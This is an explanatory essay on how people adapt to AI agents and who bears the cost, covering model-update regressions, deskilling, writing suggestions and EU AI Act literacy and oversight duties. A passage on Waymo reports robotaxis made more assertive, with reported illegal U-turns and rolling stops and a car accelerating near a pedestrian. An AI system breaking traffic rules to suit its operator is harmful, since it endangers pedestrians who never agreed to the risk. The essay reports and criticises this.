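Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked whether software could spot the errors that a model update introduces as they happen. They compared older and newer versions of small models that anyone can download. In one case, the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one answered "howler monkey". On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved.

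No single warning sign worked for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to an answer more often added useful information. Sheng and Lu also tried sending risky questions back to the old model, with some success. The results may not apply to the largest commercial models, and rerouting questions works only while the old model is still running.

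### How much skill carries over?

None of these studies directly tested whether skills transfer between AI partners by having people practise with one company's agent for weeks and then measuring how well they worked with another's. Bansal and colleagues come closest, but they changed one simple adviser in a game where people only had to learn when to trust it. In the image experiments by Jahani and colleagues, prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 did not improve results with DALL-E 2. But the researchers transferred only the prompts, and the people who wrote them might have adapted quickly if they had switched models themselves.

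A simple experiment could measure how much skill carries over from one agent to another. Researchers could have people use agent A for a month, move a random subset to agent B, and compare that subset with newcomers who had used neither agent and with people who had used B all along. If newcomers completed 50 tasks in a day, experienced users of B completed 80 and those who moved completed 65, half the skill would have carried over. If those who moved completed only 40, their old habits would be interfering.

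Until someone runs such tests, we can only guess how hard it would be to switch AI partners in the kitchen example. Switching could be almost effortless between chatbots that all accept ordinary sentences. It could be much harder with an agent that a person controls by movement, because physical habits may be slower to change than words.

### Which losses are worth preventing?

Some of these skills are not worth keeping. Nobody needs to remember how to write Graffiti's A without a crossbar, or how to speak slowly enough for a bad speech recogniser. If a new robot understands "crispy", the cook loses nothing by forgetting how to avoid the word. The waste was in having to learn these skills, so it makes more sense to criticise the old agent than its replacement.

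A skill is worth keeping if people would need it when the agent fails, or need it to notice that it has failed. By that standard, endoscopists should still be able to find adenomas, and programmers who approve an AI's code should be able to find its errors. The results on debugging in Shen and Tamkin's experiment are therefore more worrying than lower scores on remembering commands would have been. (The quiz left out writing code partly because an AI query or a web search can easily correct errors in syntax.)

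Practicing without AI may not preserve such skills on its own. In the Polish study, endoscopists were still examining patients without the software during the months when their unassisted detection fell. If AI caused the fall, this unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Practice might work better if people found out what they had missed. For example, doctors could search recorded examinations on their own, with no risk to patients, and then see what the software and other doctors had marked.

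A stable interface helps people keep using skills that depend on one partner, because they don't have to relearn commands whenever the underlying model changes. But Marvin's buttons stayed the same throughout the game, and people still lost money when it began making errors in different situations. A developer should therefore also try to keep updates from causing errors in new situations, tell people about any that do arise, and leave the old version available long enough for people to switch when it suits them. If the old version stays available forever, though, people who never update will also keep its mistakes.

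Portable settings transfer what a robot has learned about its user, but not what the user has learned about the robot. If a cook can move a robot's saved notes to a competitor's robot, the cook won't have to explain again that the oven runs hot and that the frying pan belongs by the stove. The first company will also find it harder to raise its price. But the cook will still have to work with the new robot to learn, for example, what it means by "soon".

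## Who bears the cost when conventions form around the agent?

A cook who learns what a robot means by "soon" does the work of adapting and gets the benefit. But when millions of people own the same robot, the way it works begins to affect people who don't own one. Shops may stock only pans with handles the robot can grip, and publishers may write recipes in the form it reads best. A neighbour who cooks by hand then has fewer pans to choose from, although the maker never asked the neighbour to change anything. A convention like this can suit the maker and most customers, and it lasts because a shop that stocks other pans will sell few of them.

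The total burden on users is easy to miss because each person bears so little of it. Suppose ten million people each spend a minute a week rewording requests that a chatbot has misread. Together they lose about 167,000 hours a week, but hardly anyone complains about a minute, and the lost time doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The company knows what it would cost to fix the misreadings, but not how much time its users lose without a fix.

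### Fitting people and places to the machine

In 1977, the political theorist Langdon Winner described what he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means" (quoted in Hila, 2026, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*). A cook who moves the frying pan to suit a robot has changed only the means of making dinner. But if the robot can't fold dumplings and the family gradually stops wanting them, the family's ends have changed too.

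People's tastes also change for good reasons, and the family may prefer the new dishes. One test is whether they would go back to dumplings if the robot learned to make them. The test doesn't work for the children, though, if they have never eaten a dumpling.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes a similar change in people's surroundings. Engineers call the space in which a robot can work its envelope, and Floridi argues that people increasingly "envelop" the world by reshaping it so that simple machines can succeed. A dishwasher, for example, works inside a closed box, and people buy plates that can withstand being washed in it. Floridi compares people and machines to a married couple in which one partner is flexible and the other stubborn. The flexible partner ends up doing most of the adapting, even if neither planned it.

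Adapting to a machine is often worthwhile, and few people would give up a dishwasher to keep plates with gold rims. But some people end up worse off. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star wrote about them in a 1991 essay that draws on her own allergy to onions. Ordering a hamburger without onions at McDonald's meant a long wait, so she learned to order the standard one and scrape the onions off. Other customers had no reason to notice her extra work. People who have to change their accent for a speech recogniser are in much the same position.

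### Who gives way on the street?

Self-driving cars affect many people who never ride in them. At a crossing without lights, a pedestrian and a driver play what game theorists call chicken. Each would like to go first, but both would much rather wait than collide.

Suppose a pedestrian values going first at 1, waiting at 0, and a collision at −1,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car won't stop is below about one in 1,000. Pedestrians hold back because they know that human drivers may run them over (The Register, 2016), but if a car always stops, they can step out every time.

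*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how cautious self-driving cars might change travel. Its model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity because the cars avoid risks by design, according to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time. This could encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking, but it could also slow the cars so much that fewer people want them. In a post about the paper, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

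In this game, a car that always gives way leaves its passengers worse off. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since made its cars more assertive. In an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley said that Waymo's cars used to let the other driver go whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together, but that a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to go first. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

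The same article describes a pedestrian who was surprised when a Waymo at a crossing began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) also mentions illegal U-turns and cars that slow down at stop signs without stopping. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road and had not set out to make them bend any.

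The cars have adapted to people by driving more like other drivers in San Francisco, but pedestrians who had learned the cars' old habits now have to learn new ones. An agent that serves a whole city can adapt to one group in ways that make things harder for another. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) treats a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing as equivalent to a second car at an unmarked junction. That is a reasonable simplification in a first model, but a pedestrian has much more to lose in a collision than a driver does.

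Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. If this is right, pedestrians may gain a lot from sharing the streets with robotaxis. But the figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with its own cars before they became more assertive, so we can't tell from it whether the assertive style is safer than the polite one. It also doesn't count pedestrians who wait longer to cross or start avoiding a street. Someone with a walking frame may still be on the crossing when the car moves off, and someone who is blind may not know that it has stopped.

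A city could end the game of chicken between pedestrians and robotaxis by fencing the pavement so that people could cross only at traffic lights. Floridi would call this an envelope for the cars, meaning an environment shaped to suit them. Traffic would flow more smoothly, but pedestrians would have to walk further, including those who never use a robotaxi.

### Who adapts when software finishes people's sentences?

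*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It could suggest Indian examples only after the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

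A program then scored how similar the pieces were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Indian and American pieces on the same topic averaged 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions in one country with writers who had none in the other. The suggestions brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians'.

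The researchers also trained a program to guess each writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails had little to do with food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Descriptions of the Hindu festival of Diwali also became more general. People writing alone mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those using AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

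The evidence that Indian writing became more Western is weaker than the evidence that everyone's writing became more alike. Suggestions also made writers within each country more similar, and a writer's country would be harder to guess if everyone sounded more like GPT-4o. The best evidence that Indian writing moved toward Western writing is the comparison between writers with and without suggestions, but both effects are small. The statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs of pieces as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the pieces, so the results are less certain than they look.

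The suggestions cut Indians' average time per piece from 278 seconds to 180, and Americans' from 232 to 161. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more because they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. But Indians accepted more suggestions and saved at least as much time overall.

An Indian writer in a hurry can have good reason to accept a suggestion. The losses fall partly on other people, such as a reader who learns less about Diwali or a child who grows up reading mostly general descriptions of it. Writers can't easily fix this, because suggestion tools built into email programs usually don't let them instruct the model.

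The developer could make the tool learn from each person's earlier writing. Giving Indian suggestions to everyone in India would be a cruder remedy. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favourite festival, and they would have to ignore suggestions of Diwali and type their own answer.

### When everyone stops checking

Hila uses game theory to explain how choices that make sense for each person can leave everyone worse off. The players are people who use AI in one of five ways. The most careful accept a conclusion only when they can justify it themselves. Some develop ideas with the AI over several turns, some check its answers before using them, and some check only when an error would have serious consequences. The least careful delegate, accepting the AI's answers by default. People move between these approaches as they gain or lose trust in the AI, notice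 errors, and learn how much work checking takes.

Hila adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who showed how an inferior technology can win because so many people already use it. The value of delegating is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort involved, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others. Quality may rise at first, but it falls once enough people delegate, because errors spread unnoticed and people get worse at spotting them.

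In an invented example, a share n of people, from 0 to 1, delegate, and the rest check the work. Checked work has a quality of 10 and takes two hours, while delegated work has a quality of 10 − 6n and takes one hour. Each person's score is quality per hour plus a bonus of up to 2 points, proportional to the share of people who work the same way. Someone who checks therefore scores 10/2 + 2(1 − n), and someone who delegates scores 10 − 6n + 2n.

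| What other people do | Value of checking | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| All check | 7 | 10 |
| Half delegate | 6 | 8 |
| All delegate | 5 | 6 |

Each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 6, although they would all get 7 if everyone checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila calls the outcome delegation lock-in.

Hila describes two other possible outcomes. In one, a lasting minority keeps checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand the answer. In the other, institutions require people to disclose how they used AI and show where their claims come from. Such rules change the payoffs. With the numbers above, a penalty of 2 points for delegating would lead half of people to check, and a penalty of more than 3 would lead everyone to check.

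A small team may not need penalties. Hila treats disclosing AI use as a coordination problem, like deciding where to keep the pans, so the team can switch to the better arrangement by agreeing on it.

The model's conclusions depend on the numbers. If quality falls faster, following 10 − 8n, delegating stops being the better choice once three-quarters of people do it. The population settles there and everyone gets 5.5, less than they got when everyone delegated in the first example. So the fact that some users remain careful doesn't show that the arrangement is working well.

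Hila offers no data, and the colonoscopy studies showed mixed evidence for one of the main assumptions, that people lose the ability to check. The payoffs also cover only the people who choose how to use the AI, so they leave out people like a tenant who may lose a home because their lawyer didn't check an AI-written lease.

### Four principles for sharing the cost

Suppose pedestrians in one town wave cars on with a hand signal that a company's robotaxis can't read. The company could teach its cars the signal for $500,000, or 100,000 pedestrians could each spend ten minutes learning to use a button on their phones. If their time is worth $12 an hour, that costs them $2 each, or $200,000 in total.

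One principle is that whoever can adapt most easily should do so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Under this principle, the pedestrians in this example should learn to use the button.

Another principle is that whoever profits should pay, which here seems to mean the company. The two principles are compatible if one side adapts and the other pays. The company could give each pedestrian $2 and still save $300,000. But few people would bother to claim $2, so the company would probably keep most of the money unless the town collected it on their behalf. It is also hard to say who profits, because passengers get a service they want and pedestrians may get safer streets.

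A third principle is that everyone should bear an equal burden. Equal time isn't always an equal burden, since ten minutes is harder to spare for someone with two jobs than for someone with a free afternoon. Equality can also make things worse. A developer could divide the burden of unsuitable writing suggestions more equally by showing Americans Indian suggestions half the time, but that would annoy more people without helping anyone.

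The fourth principle protects people who cannot adapt. Suppose 1,000 of the pedestrians can't use the button, perhaps because they have no phone, and must take a five-minute detour every day. Each loses about 30 hours a year, worth $365. Adding the other pedestrians' learning time brings the first-year total to $563,000, so teaching the cars is now cheaper. A company that had counted only the ten minutes of learning would have chosen the wrong solution even by the first principle.

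If only 100 people can't use the button, the first-year total is about $236,000. Teaching the cars would become cheaper only after more than eight years, so the first and fourth principles conflict. The 100 people seem to have the stronger claim, because they lose the use of a street while everyone else loses ten minutes. But the company doesn't have to spend whatever it takes to retrain its cars, since it might protect the same people for less by paying for a crossing with lights.

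### What European law asks of firms and their staff

The original Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required firms that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened this duty in July 2026. Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new wording as a compromise between the Council, which represents EU governments and wanted a voluntary approach, and the Parliament, which wanted stricter rules.

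Firms still have to consider what their staff already know, how they will use the AI, and whom they will use it on. Giving everyone the same short video would probably not be enough. The duty also covers contractors and others who operate AI on the firm's behalf.

The 2024 Act has separate rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires firms that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments delay these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated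 products, while the weaker literacy duty already applies.

The European Commission can limit Article 14 for products where other EU law gives people at least equal protection. AI in industrial machinery, which can include factory robots, now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add the relevant design requirements to that law, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

The literacy duty makes firms support their staff's learning, which fits the principle that whoever profits should bear the burden. But it doesn't require firms to change an AI system so that people have less to learn, or to train the people it is used on. A company that screens job applications with AI must support AI literacy among its recruiters, but not among applicants who rewrite their CVs to suit the software. Once the oversight rules apply, a trained recruiter may be able to correct the software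 when it rejects a good applicant for an unusual CV, but can't help people who never applied because they expected the software to reject them.
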